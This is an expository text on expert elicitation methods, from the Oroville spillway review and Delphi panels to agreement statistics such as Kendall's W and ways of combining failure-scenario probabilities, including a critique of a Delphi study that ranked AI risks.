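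The investigators also disagreed about how the chute failure began. The forensic team thought that water pressure had lifted the slab. Another panel, appointed by FERC, thought it equally plausible that water had slowly washed soil from beneath the slab for 50 years until the concrete sank by perhaps a few inches, letting the fast-moving water catch its edge. *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) sets out this second account. If that account is right, the 2014 entry also lacked the slow first stage, which engineers might have detected by measuring the drain flows and checking whether the water was muddy.

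### Why the team dismissed the right scenarios

Part of the problem was that the reviews defined failure as an uncontrolled release of the reservoir. The 2014 team considered two entries in which a power cut or a stuck gate sent water over the emergency spillway, but dropped both because spillways are meant to carry water. The definition could therefore exclude an event that forces 188,000 people from their homes. FERC's later guideline also counts a harmful breakdown of part of a project as a failure.

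The team also relied heavily on a geologist from the dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, who took part in all three reviews and expressed great confidence in the rock. Other participants told the forensic team that his opinions were "more than strong." The department's staff trusted the outside consultants' judgment, and the consultants relied on the department for the geology.

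The team had some of the evidence against him. Participants remembered studying geological maps that showed large areas of weathered rock where the chute later failed. But the 160 documents the team cited did not include the detailed drilling records, and the team apparently never looked at the chute's design drawings. J. David Rogers, a geological engineer who visited the site after the failure, told KQED that the reviewers had no "easy means" of finding out how weak the material was. That defense is hard to accept in full, because someone with the time and expertise to read the maps closely could at least have asked for the drilling records.

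The team's expertise also affected where it looked. A structural engineer was interested in the gates and their supports, so the team discussed them at length. The team had no specialist in spillway hydraulics, so nobody took the same interest in the chute. The department's staff knew about the repairs and the drain flows, but the forensic team thought the discussion of the chute never became detailed enough to prompt the staff to mention them. The chute failure was already on the list, so asking whether anyone had more failures to add wouldn't have helped much, but asking what crews kept having to repair might have.

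The forensic team attributed the outcome to the method as well as the people. It called the method very useful and probably adequate for most dams, but thought it handled large, complicated systems poorly. Describing each failure as a single chain of events makes it easy to miss interactions and to dismiss a whole scenario because of one factual error. The team also saw signs of groupthink, in which members go along with an apparent consensus to preserve harmony.

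The US Army Corps of Engineers, which runs its own version of the method, considered whether it would have done better. It thought its team would probably have identified both spillway failures but rated the risk as small, and would probably not have connected them. The Corps already knew the outcome, but hindsight usually makes people overestimate what they would have foreseen, so its modest answer is fairly convincing.

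### Outsiders and original records

In 2005, when the dam's license was up for renewal, three outside groups, including Friends of the River and the Sierra Club, warned that the hillside below the emergency spillway could erode. FERC asked the department to look into it. After a brief review, the same geologist wrote a memo concluding that the bedrock would not erode, although data attached to the memo indicated a considerable depth of erodible rock. The memo, which the outside warning had prompted, was among the 2014 team's documents and made later reviewers more confident.

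Independent consultants had also inspected the dam for safety every five years, eight times in all. Hendron and colleagues found that parts of these inspections only updated existing information. Successive reports described the rock under the chute as competent or excellent, contrary to the geological map made during construction. An outside reviewer who reads only the previous reviewer's summary adds little independent scrutiny.

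Hendron's panel recommended a standing board of at least five specialists, who would serve for five to ten years and examine the reviews of five to ten high-hazard dams each year. They would compare the design drawings with the dams as built and check the original calculations. The panel also wanted fewer people to vote on failure scenarios and the independent consultants to have the final say. Giving the consultants the final say might not have changed the result in 2014, since they had also accepted the geologist's account. The Independent Forensic Team preferred that teams decide by consensus and record dissenting opinions, and suggested that any vote be silent. At Oroville, however, participants recalled no disagreement about whether the rock would erode back to the reservoir, so there may have been no dissent to record.

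The forensic team also suggested more time to read documents beforehand, separate specialist groups for different parts of a dam, and a master list of failures that have happened elsewhere, provided the list didn't limit the search. For complex parts like gated spillways, it proposed adding a more structured method, such as FMEA, which might reveal interactions between components. But the hospital teams used FMEA, agreed on all five steps of the process, and still produced lists with only 17 entries in common.

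The strongest remedy the forensic team proposed was a full review starting from the original records, which it thought would probably have revealed the weak rock and the potential for both spillway failures. At a large dam, such a review could take a dedicated team months, or more than a year. Even if the 2014 team had kept the two scenarios on its list and recommended further study, the forensic team doubted that the department would have done that study before February 2017, because the department had other priorities.

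## How experts select items and how agreement is measured

The 2014 team at Oroville judged its scenarios together, and participants recalled no dispute about the erosion. This could mean that each member found the evidence convincing or that most of them simply trusted the geologist. If each member had marked the list alone before the discussion, the marked copies would show which.

### Selecting alone, then talking

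In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see one another's answers. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated each student in a separate cubicle, and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Every student answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between attempts, the students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

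When people saw each other's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. Suppose the true figure is 100 and two people guess 90 and 190. Their average is 140, and their range includes the true figure. After seeing each other's guesses, they say 130 and 150. The average is still 140, but a reader of the new answers will think the true figure is probably above 130.

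Lorenz and colleagues explain this with an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem:

(truth − average)² = average of (truth − estimate)² − variance of the estimates

In the example, the average squared error of the two people falls from 4,100 to 1,700 and the variance from 2,500 to 100, so the squared error of their average stays at 1,600. Their spread is no longer a guide to how wrong the average might be. Similarly, in Zurich the true answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. An observer counting outward from the middle had to include about one more estimate on each side to reach the truth than in groups that saw no other answers. The students who saw other answers also gained more confidence than those who didn't.

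This is the main reason to have experts select alone. The freezer family treated the matching selections as evidence, but they would have been much weaker evidence if the repairer had watched the electrician fill in the sheet.

Discussion after private estimates may still help. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), a reply to the Zurich study, reports an experiment in which about 280 students at the University of Pennsylvania made private estimates on 16 questions. About two-thirds then discussed each question for 90 seconds in online groups of eight to ten and estimated again. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who estimated twice without discussion did not improve on any.

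One possible explanation is that the Zurich students saw only numbers, while the Pennsylvania students could give reasons. Rowe and Wright's earlier experiment, reported in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, fits this explanation. People who received other participants' reasons changed their forecasts less readily than people who received averages, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. Reasons may not fully explain the conflicting results, since *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* links them to how the first estimates are distributed. All these experiments used numerical estimates, so they apply to selections from a list only by analogy.

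A panel can get both benefits by recording private selections, discussing the reasons, and then letting everyone select again. The analyst should keep both sets of selections. The first shows how far the experts agreed before they influenced one another, and comparing the two sets shows who changed their selections. An expert who changes a selection without giving a reason may only be following the others.

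### Choosing, ranking and rating

Asking experts to choose exactly three items gives each of them the same number of votes and makes chance agreement easy to calculate. But experts with two serious worries have to pick a third item they consider less serious, and those with four have to drop one. Asking for up to three items avoids the first problem. The analyst then needs to report how many items experts chose, because the share of experts selecting each item will be lower, on average, in a panel that averages two choices than in one that averages three.

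If experts may choose any number of entries, their selections also reflect how readily they mark an entry. Suppose one expert marks 18 of 24 entries and another marks two. The first casts nine times as many votes as the second. Even if both chose at random, the first expert's selection would include 1.5 of the second's two choices on average, so they would seem to agree.

Ranking records the order of the items, which simple selection does not. It also takes more work, and the extra effort is less useful toward the bottom of the list. Most people can say what worries them most, but few have a real opinion on whether an item belongs 17th or 18th.

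Experts can instead rate the importance of each item separately, for example as high, medium or low. Rating doesn't force them to prioritize some items over others, so an expert can rate everything "high." Such ratings may be honest, but they don't help anyone decide what to examine first.

### Rating importance and knowledge separately

Nuclear engineers often have experts rate each item for its importance and for how well people understand it, then record the ratings in a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* describes the method as a systematic way to gather and rank experts' information for a particular decision, such as what research to fund. A phenomenon in these tables is usually a physical process, like the corrosion of a fuel rod's metal casing, so it tends to be one step in a failure scenario rather than the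 whole scenario.

The Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ) used four grades for importance (high, medium, low and not applicable) and three for knowledge (known, partially known and unknown). Its experts graded importance by how much an item influenced the "figure of merit," the outcome that matters for the decision. The freezer panel's figure of merit was food the family would have to throw away.

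The most useful entries are often important but poorly understood. In a study of a gas-cooled reactor, an NRC panel singled out phenomena that combined high importance with medium to low knowledge, including coolant that bypasses its intended path through the core during normal operation. In the freezer example, if all the experts rate the compressor as highly important but none knows how old it is, the family can look for the receipt before asking anyone for a probability. A simple top-three selection would have treated the compressor and the door alike, even though everyone understands how a door gets left ajar.

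However, the two ratings are not fully independent. An expert who barely understands a process may also misjudge how much it matters, and a rating of "low importance, unknown" could mean that nobody has looked into it. The knowledge rating also depends on people recognizing what they don't know. At Oroville, a separate knowledge column would have made the team ask how well it knew the rock beneath the chute, but the geologist would probably have answered "known."

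Panels also differ in how they turn individual ratings into a group rating. NRC's *Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs) for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* explains that earlier panels typically had six to eight members, who could usually agree on a single importance rank for each phenomenon. A 22-member panel studying reactor fuel that had been in use unusually long took votes instead and reported how many members chose each rank. Members voted only where they had a firm opinion.

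Vote counts show disagreement that a single agreed rank would hide, and letting members abstain keeps guesses out of the table. But abstentions can make agreement look broader than it is. If five members vote "high" and 17 abstain, the vote is unanimous, even though most of the panel has no firm view. Readers therefore need the number of voters as well as the result.

### Narrowing a list and then ranking it

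The ranking-type Delphi uses selection mainly to shorten a list before ranking it, and keeps the anonymous rounds and feedback of the ordinary Delphi method. *Delphi Method Variants in Information Systems Research* (Strasser, 2017) describes it as a way to reach consensus on the relative importance of a set of issues. Schmidt (1997) set out a standard procedure because earlier ranking-type studies had no definitive method and little statistical support for their conclusions.

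The procedure has three phases. Experts first answer an open question, and the researchers merge similar answers into one list. Each expert then selects the most important items, and the researchers drop items that too few experts selected. Finally, the experts rank the remaining items, over several rounds if necessary.

In *The Delphi Technique*, Gray (2016) describes trying this for a doctoral dissertation on moving electronic health records to the cloud. In the first round, 21 experts suggested factors that make such projects succeed, and Gray merged their answers into a list of 88. In the second round, 22 experts each chose ten. Schmidt recommends that experts select at least 10 percent of the items, or more if the list has fewer than 100. Gray wanted to keep the factors that at least half the panel had chosen, which he hoped would leave 20.

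The experts agreed on very little. Gray found that he had left many similar factors separate, so people with the same concern had voted for different entries. He merged more of them, dropped those with no votes, and restored two that the literature supported, leaving 37. Agreement rose even though no expert had changed a vote.

A strict 50 percent rule could not have let so many factors through. If 22 experts cast ten votes each, there are 220 votes, and a factor needs 11 to pass, so at most 20 factors can pass, however the researcher merges them. Gray had divided the panel into three professional groups and may have kept factors that half of one group had chosen.

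In the third round, the experts each chose 20 of the 37 factors and ranked them. Gray reports consensus on which factors belonged in the top 20 but very little on their order. The consensus on membership is hard to interpret because an expert choosing 20 of 37 at random would include any given factor 54 percent of the time. If Gray again used a 50 percent threshold, the average factor would pass by chance.

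Narrowing a list by votes is also riskier for failure scenarios than for success factors. A project manager can safely ignore a success factor that only one person in 22 thinks important. But if only the operator knows that a gate sticks, that scenario will get one vote, and a 50 percent rule will remove it. The panel should ask a lone voter for a reason before dropping any scenario.

### Shares, overlaps and Kendall's W

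The simplest measure of agreement is the share of experts who selected an item. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show who agreed with whom. Suppose 20 experts each choose three of the freezer family's six entries. Ten choose the door, the breaker and the compressor, and the other ten choose the street power, the plug and the dial, so every entry gets 50 percent. Every entry would also get about 50 percent if all 20 had chosen at random, so you can't tell from the shares alone whether the panel has two groups with firm, opposing views or no opinions at all.

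Overlap, the number of items that two experts both selected, does distinguish the two panels. Two experts from the same camp have all three items in common and two from opposite camps have none, while two who choose at random usually have one or two. The analyst has to look at individual pairs, because the average over all pairs depends only on the share of experts who selected each item and is nearly the same in both panels.

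When people choose different numbers of items, their overlap must also be expressed as a share of some total, and the choice of total affects how large the overlap looks. The two hospital teams that studied antibiotics each listed 50 failures and had 17 in common. That is 34 percent of each team's list, but 20 percent of the 83 failures on the combined list.

For full rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. Suppose m experts each rank n items from 1 to n without ties. The analyst adds up the ranks that each item received. If Rᵢ is the total for item i, the average total is m(n + 1)/2, and S measures how far the totals lie from it:

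S = Σ (Rᵢ − m(n + 1)/2)²

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W ranges from 0, when the rankings cancel out and every item has the same total, to 1, when everyone gives the same ranking and the totals are as far apart as possible.

In the freezer example, the electrician and the repairer both ranked the door first, the breaker second and the compressor third, judging by their estimates. The neighbor gave the reverse order. The rank totals are 5, 6 and 7, so S is 2 and W = 24/216, or about 0.11. For the electrician and the repairer alone, W is 1 even though their estimated totals are far apart, because W depends only on the order of the estimates, not their size.

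W means little without the number of experts. If rankings are random, W averages 1/m for m experts, which is 0.33 for three and 0.05 for 22. The freezer panel's 0.11 is lower than random rankings would usually give.

With a large panel, by contrast, a researcher could truthfully report "statistically significant agreement" even when one expert's ranking is almost no help in predicting another's. When 22 experts rank 20 items, W needs to be only slightly above 0.07 to pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance. The average correlation between two experts' rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of experts, so a W of 0.08 on this panel corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.04.

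W also gives as much weight to the bottom of a ranking as to the top. If all 22 experts ranked the same three items at the top in the same order but ranked the other 17 at random, W would be only about 0.4, even though the panel agreed completely on what matters most.

### How much agreement chance would produce

Suppose each expert chooses three items at random from a list of 24. Each expert has a 3/24, or 12.5 percent, chance of choosing any given item, so on average 12.5 percent of the panel chooses each item. For any two experts, each of the first expert's three items has a 12.5 percent chance of being among the second's, so on average they share 3 × 0.125 = 0.375 items.

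To find how often they share at least one, it is easier to calculate how often they share none. The second expert has 2,024 possible selections of three from 24. In 1,330 of these, all three come from the 21 items that the first expert left out. The chance of at least one shared item is therefore

1 − 1,330/2,024 = 0.343

or 34.3 percent. A short list gives very different results:

| Items that two random choosers share | Three choices from 24 | Three choices from 6 |
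|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 5% |
| One | 31.1% | 45% |
| Two | 3.1% | 45% |
| Three | 0.05% | 5% |
| Average number shared | 0.375 | 1.5 |

When the freezer family first compared selections, the electrician and the repairer had two of three items in common. That overlap is weaker evidence of agreement on a short list than on a long one. Two people choosing three items at random would match at least that well half the time on a list of six, but only about one time in 31 on a list of 24.

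Experts don't choose at random, and some entries may be on the list only for completeness. If nobody would seriously choose 12 of the 24, each expert is choosing three from the other 12, and the chance that two random selections share at least one entry rises to 62 percent. Adding implausible entries to a list can therefore make a panel's agreement look stronger than it is. The random baseline is still useful as a minimum, since agreement at that level isn't evidence of shared judgment.

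### Where "consensus" begins

Researchers must judge how much agreement counts as "consensus," because no calculation can settle it. Giannarou and Zervas (2014), in *Using Delphi technique to build consensus in practice*, compared 32 Delphi studies in business and management and found no common practice. Twelve used the standard deviation. Others used the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers), the percentage of experts in a given category, Kendall's W, or some combination.

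Cut-offs also varied. Giannarou and Zervas cite one rule that 51 percent of answers in one category is enough for agreement, and another that 75 percent should lie within two points of the mean on a ten-point scale. Researchers have set the limit for the interquartile range at 2.5 in one case and 1 in others. Giannarou and Zervas recommend using three measures together because they don't consider any single one adequate.

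A consensus cut-off that works on one rating scale can be meaningless on another. One rule counts a standard deviation below 1.5 as consensus. On a ten-point scale, answers must be fairly close to meet that rule. On a five-point scale, experts who split evenly among all five answers would meet it, because their standard deviation would be about 1.41.

Researchers can at least choose the cut-off for agreement before seeing the answers and publish the full distribution, so that readers can apply their own. They should not keep adding rounds until the panel reaches the cut-off. Rowe and Wright advise stopping once answers are stable, even if the experts still disagree.

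### A panel of 272 experts on AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. They started from an existing list, for which other researchers had collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups, including loss of privacy, fraud and scams, environmental harm, and AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

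These entries are much broader than the failure scenarios that dam engineers write. "Governance failure" has no particular first cause or outcome, so two experts who choose it may be thinking of different events. None of the 24 entries is an "other" category.

The experts answered several kinds of question, and not everyone answered all of them:

| Question | Who answered | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
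| How severe will the harm be? | Experts on that risk | 100 percentage points divided among five levels of severity |
| Who is vulnerable, and who is responsible? | Experts on that risk | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Which risks concern you most over the next five years? | Experts in any of the fields | Up to three choices from all 24 |

The number of people who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues asked participants to select their top concerns rather than rank all 24 risks, because ranking that many is tiring and gives unreliable results near the bottom. Experts in a pilot test had also found it artificial to rank beyond the first few.

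Experts most often selected AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation (22.1 percent), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6 percent each). Each expert could choose up to three of 24 risks, so the average risk would get 12.5 percent if everyone used all three choices. If a few hundred people chose at random, the most popular risk would probably get about 17 percent. The experts clearly had some priorities in common, although nearly three-quarters of them did not select even the most popular risk.

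If every expert chose three items, the five published percentages imply that two experts had between about 0.44 and 0.65 items in common on average, compared with 0.375 if they had chosen at random. Most pairs probably shared one top concern or none.

Saeri and colleagues write that all 272 experts saw the full list for this question, but fewer appear to have answered, because no whole number of people out of 272 comes to 21.6 percent. A total of 213 fits all five percentages, and 214 experts completed the third round.

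How finely the list divides the risks also affects how many experts choose each entry. The study's entry for weapons and cyberattacks covers deliberate misuse of AI, while its entry for dangerous capabilities covers harm from misuse, accident or misaligned goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either. If the two entries had been one, between 26.8 and 48.4 percent of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many had picked both.

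### When selections and ratings disagree

Three of the five most often selected risks were also among the five with the highest average severity. Overreliance on AI, which covers people trusting AI too much or becoming emotionally dependent on it, ranked 8th by selection but 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may select risks outside their field because those risks are prominent, or may care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture well. The scale covered deaths, financial losses, damage to democracy and other large harms. An expert could reasonably worry about millions of people losing confidence in their own judgment without expecting a million deaths.

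The two rankings also come from different groups. Only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance were eligible to rate its severity, while experts in any field could select it as a concern. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing the selections and severity ratings of the same 111 people. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The three risks rated most severe all averaged 3.49 on the five-point scale, and the fifth averaged 3.44.

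For vulnerability and responsibility, the study defined consensus as at least 90 percent of answers lying within one point of the median and more than 60 percent lying exactly on it. The supplement gives the second condition as more than 50 percent, and several chart captions mention only the first condition. Suppose 20 experts rate how vulnerable the public is to fraud. Eleven answer 4, eight answer 3 or 5, and one answers 1. The median is 4, with 95 percent of answers within one point of it and 55 percent on it, so the ratings meet the supplement's definition of consensus but not the main text's.

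The experts reached consensus far more often on extreme ratings. Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, 81 percent met the standard, compared with 14 percent of those with a median of 3. The five-point scale affects this gap in two opposing ways. When the median is 5, at least half the experts answered 5, so the rating already meets or nearly meets the condition for answers at the median. But the 90 percent condition is harder to meet at the top of the scale, because only two answers (4 and 5) are within one point of 5, while three are within one point of 3. The large gap therefore probably reflects some real agreement about who is most exposed.

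For severity, each expert gave a probability distribution rather than a single rating, so Saeri and colleagues reported averages instead of applying this rule. The averages clustered around "substantial," but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, which the study defined by thresholds such as more than a million deaths.

The experts gave numerical ratings from the first round, so the study did not record which risks they would have selected before rating them. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's ratings and other experts' reasons, with their own earlier answers already filled in. To learn whether agreement on priorities leads to closer estimates, the researchers would have needed to record each expert's top three risks before showing them any ratings, and compare the severity estimates of experts who had chosen the same risks with those of experts who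 had not.

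## From selected scenarios to a total probability

Once experts have selected the scenarios that matter most, an analyst can build a numerical model by breaking each scenario into steps, getting a probability for each step, and combining the scenarios into a total probability. That total also depends on which scenarios the panel dropped beforehand and how finely the list divides the rest.

### Multiplying along a chain

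Suppose the freezer family is planning a longer trip. For "breaker trips" to spoil the food, the breaker has to trip while they are away, the neighbor has to miss it on her next visit to the cat, and the food has to thaw before she does notice. The electrician gives the breaker a 4 percent chance of tripping. If it trips, he thinks the neighbor has a 50 percent chance of missing it, and if she misses it, the food has a 50 percent chance of thawing in time. The probability of the whole scenario is

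0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If storms cause most breaker trips and also keep the neighbor at home, she might have a 90 percent chance of missing a tripped breaker, even though she would notice it on most ordinary days. The scenario's probability would then be 1.8 percent.

Dam engineers draw such chains as event trees, diagrams in which each uncertain step branches into its possible outcomes. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees* divides internal erosion into six steps: the dam has a flaw, erosion starts there, it continues, it progresses, people fail to stop it, and the dam breaches. An engineer estimating the probability of the third step has to assume the flaw exists and erosion has begun, however unlikely either is.

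Dividing a step in two should leave the scenario's probability unchanged. If a step has a 50 percent chance, the probabilities of its two halves must multiply to 50 percent, so each is about 71 percent if they are equal. But an expert who is unsure may say "50 percent" for every step. The same scenario then gets a probability of about 3 percent if it is divided into five steps and 0.1 percent if it is divided into ten. The Bureau of Reclamation warns analysts not to let the risk estimate depend on the number of branches in this way.

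### Combining the scenarios

After working through the other chains, the electrician has 2 percent for the door, 1 percent for the breaker and 0.5 percent for the compressor. If the scenarios are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of another, the food survives only when all three fail to happen. The probability that at least one happens is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and ∏ means multiplying over all the scenarios. Here that is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995) = 0.0347, or about 3.5 percent.

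Adding the three also gives 3.5 percent, because two of them rarely happen on the same trip. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Combining and Portraying Risks* (2019), adding overstates the total by less than about 5 percent as long as the sum stays below 0.1. The error grows with larger probabilities. In the bureau's example, a dam could fail in three ways during an earthquake, with probabilities of 30, 10 and 20 percent. These add up to 60 percent, but the formula gives 49.6 percent.

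Adding the scenarios' probabilities gives the exact total when the scenarios exclude each other. A year's largest flood can't be both below and above ten feet, so an analyst who has calculated the probability of a failure in each kind of year can add the two.

Shared causes are harder. When scenarios tend to happen together, the formula counts some bad trips more than once, and the total lies somewhere between two limits:

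largest pᵢ ≤ P ≤ 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

For the freezer, the total probability is therefore between 2 and 3.5 percent. It would be 2 percent if the breaker and the compressor failed only on trips when someone had also left the door ajar. If one scenario is much more probable than the rest, the two limits are nearly equal and the analyst can ignore how much the scenarios overlap.

Another of the bureau's examples shows that analysts must apply the formula before they multiply by the probability of the event that could cause the failures. An earthquake that strikes about once in 50,000 years would give a dam a 50 percent chance of failing because its soil liquefies and a 90 percent chance of failing because a concrete section slides. Applying the formula to the two yearly failure probabilities subtracts almost nothing because both are so small, and the total comes to 1.4 in 50,000. Applying it to the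 chances of failure given the earthquake yields 1 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 95 percent. Multiplying that by the yearly chance of the earthquake gives a total of 0.95 in 50,000, which is 32 percent lower. The bureau notes that a change of this size may not affect a decision, since engineers usually plot these risks on scales where each division is ten times the last.

A shared cause has the opposite effect when a failure needs several things to go wrong together. If two spillway gates each have an independent 1 percent chance of jamming, the chance that both jam is 0.01 percent. If the same power cut disables both, that chance could be as high as 1 percent.

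### What screening removes

Suppose the family's list for the longer trip had 13 entries, and the panel selected three. Each of the ten others has a probability of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the figure for the door, and all 13 are independent. Including them raises the total from 3.5 to 5.4 percent:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.998¹⁰) = 0.054

By dropping ten entries that nobody thought important, the family would lose more than a third of the risk.

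SRK Consulting, a firm that advises on mine-waste dams, objects to any such screening. It calls considering only "credible" scenarios censorship, and would let every scenario into the assessment so that the results show which ones are far-fetched. It argues mainly that experts have seen too little to rule anything out. By its figures, 3,500 of these dams together operate for about 30 million hours a year and suffer three or four major failures. Someone who watched a single dam for 10,000 hours would have about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a major failure, so never having seen a particular failure is almost no evidence that it can't happen.

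SRK adds that ten experts are hardly better than one because they gained their experience in the same years. This is less convincing, because ten experts at ten dams have ten times as much experience between them, although their chance of having seen a major failure would still be only about 1 percent. Experts can also rule out a failure for better reasons than never having seen it. The dam team that found construction records showing no soil left to liquefy did not need to estimate the chance of liquefaction. SRK also has a commercial interest in the argument, which it uses to promote its own tool. That tool replaces failure modes with more than 30 indicators of a dam's condition.

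The usual reply is that experts' time is limited. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) repeat advice that about 20 questions a day is reasonable, though they know of no study that has measured how a longer list affects the answers. With three steps per scenario, the family's full list would need 39 questions, or about two days, while the three selected scenarios need nine questions.

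Shared causes make the number of probabilities to estimate grow much faster. If a yes-or-no outcome depends on five yes-or-no causes, the causes can combine in 32 ways, and each combination needs its own probability. Hanea, Hilton and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, when they modeled how an oyster parasite might spread in New Zealand. They got the experts to agree on a diagram of causes and effects before discussing any numbers, then described each link with a single correlation instead of a full table of probabilities. They still had to ask the experts about more than 100 quantities.

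FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) offer a compromise. Experts first place every identified failure in a broad category of likelihood and another of consequence, with each expert choosing a likelihood privately before the discussion. The full numerical analysis then typically covers only failures rated "credible and significant" in this first stage.

This saves time but can leave the small entries out of the total. An analyst can limit the loss by setting the cut-off according to how many entries it removes. If a cut-off of t removes k entries, together they can add at most about k × t to the total. To keep the loss from ten entries below 0.1 percentage points, the family would need a cut-off of 0.01 percent. Alternatively, it could keep its three selections and also ask how many of 1,000 such trips any of the other ten entries would ruin.

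### A 5 percent threshold

In *A structured elicitation method to identify key direct risk factors*, Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2015) used a much higher cut-off. They brought ten experts together to decide what most threatened the plants and animals around Lake Bryde in Western Australia. The experts paired 23 risk factors, such as salinity and predation, with 14 groups of living things, such as waterbirds and salmon gum woodland. For each pairing, they considered how likely the factor was to make the group lose any of its characteristic species within 20 years if management stayed the same. Before giving private estimates, they jointly discarded every pairing with a chance of 5 percent or less.

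The published counts don't add up. There are 23 × 14 = 322 pairings, but the paper reports that the experts removed 297 and kept 53, which makes 350. The 53 appears again in the account of the detailed assessment, so the 297 is probably wrong and should be 269. Since 350 is 14 × 25, the wrong figure may come from an earlier list with 25 factors. The paper's table of factors also doesn't mark disease as having passed the screening, but disease appears in the results as a threat to two groups.

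Whichever count is right, the experts discarded more than four-fifths of the pairings. Discarding 269 removed about 19 per group on average. If each of those 19 independently had a 1 percent chance of causing a loss, the chance of at least one loss would be 17 percent. At 5 percent each, it would be 62 percent. Many of the individual chances were probably close to zero, and Smith and colleagues wanted to know which threats to manage first, not the total risk to each group. The threshold is easier to defend for that purpose, but it would be a poor choice for estimating a total. Spread over 20 years, a 5 percent chance is about 0.26 percent a year, more than 2,500 times the level at which FERC lets a dam team call a failure clearly negligible.

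The study also shows how little a panel learns about its own screening errors. The group kept 53 pairings, but the detailed results list only 34 as threats, so the experts' private estimates apparently put about 19 of the 53 at 5 percent or lower. Nobody made private estimates for the discarded pairings, so the study can't show how many the group wrongly dropped. Private estimates for 20 of those, chosen at random, would have given some idea.

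### How the list's divisions change the numbers

These calculations treat an expert's probability for a scenario as fixed, but it can change with how the list describes and divides the possibilities, as the experiment with the car that wouldn't start suggested. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this more generally by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. People tend to judge "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" more probable than "death in an accident," although the two mean the same thing. Psychologists call this effect unpacking.

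In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100 percent probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above." The other half did the same with a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

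| Average probability | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy | 50% | 69% |

The second row covers the same illnesses in both columns, so its figures should have matched. The doctors surely knew about appendicitis, a textbook cause of pain in that spot. Seeing the word may have reminded them of it or just made it more prominent.

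The same researchers then asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in the hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164 percent. Medical students in Toronto each estimated the probability of one of just two outcomes, that he would survive his hospital stay or that he would die during it, and their average answers added up to 99 percent.

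A different explanation is that the number of entries itself affects the estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean toward an even split among whatever events the analyst has listed. They call this partition dependence and suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* counts an earlier experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich among the classics on the subject. In that experiment, some people judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, while others judged the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day.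 Answers leaned toward one-half for the first question and one-seventh for the second.

Partition dependence could explain much of the Stanford results. An even split would give gastroenteritis 33 percent on the short, three-entry list and 17 percent on the long, six-entry one. The doctors' averages were 31 and 16 percent. Partition dependence also fits the heart attack results. If each physician leans toward 50 percent for the one outcome in the question, four such answers will add up to more than 100 percent, but two need not. These experiments therefore can't distinguish between the two theories.

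For rare failures, even a slight lean matters. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a mixture of what a person believes about an event and a prior belief that all the possibilities are equally likely. In a simple version,

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

where n is the number of listed possibilities and w is the weight on the even split. Suppose an engineer believes that a valve has a 0.1 percent chance of sticking, and the question offers two possibilities, "sticks" and "doesn't stick." If w is only 1 percent, the engineer will answer about 0.6 percent, six times too high. The weight here is invented, but every yes-or-no step in an event tree has this form.

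Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which unpacking an event into more detail could make it seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. They attribute this to the difficulty of taking in a longer description, which people treat as a sign that the event is improbable. Specialists usually have the details in mind, so an analyst can't assume that a more detailed list will raise their estimates.

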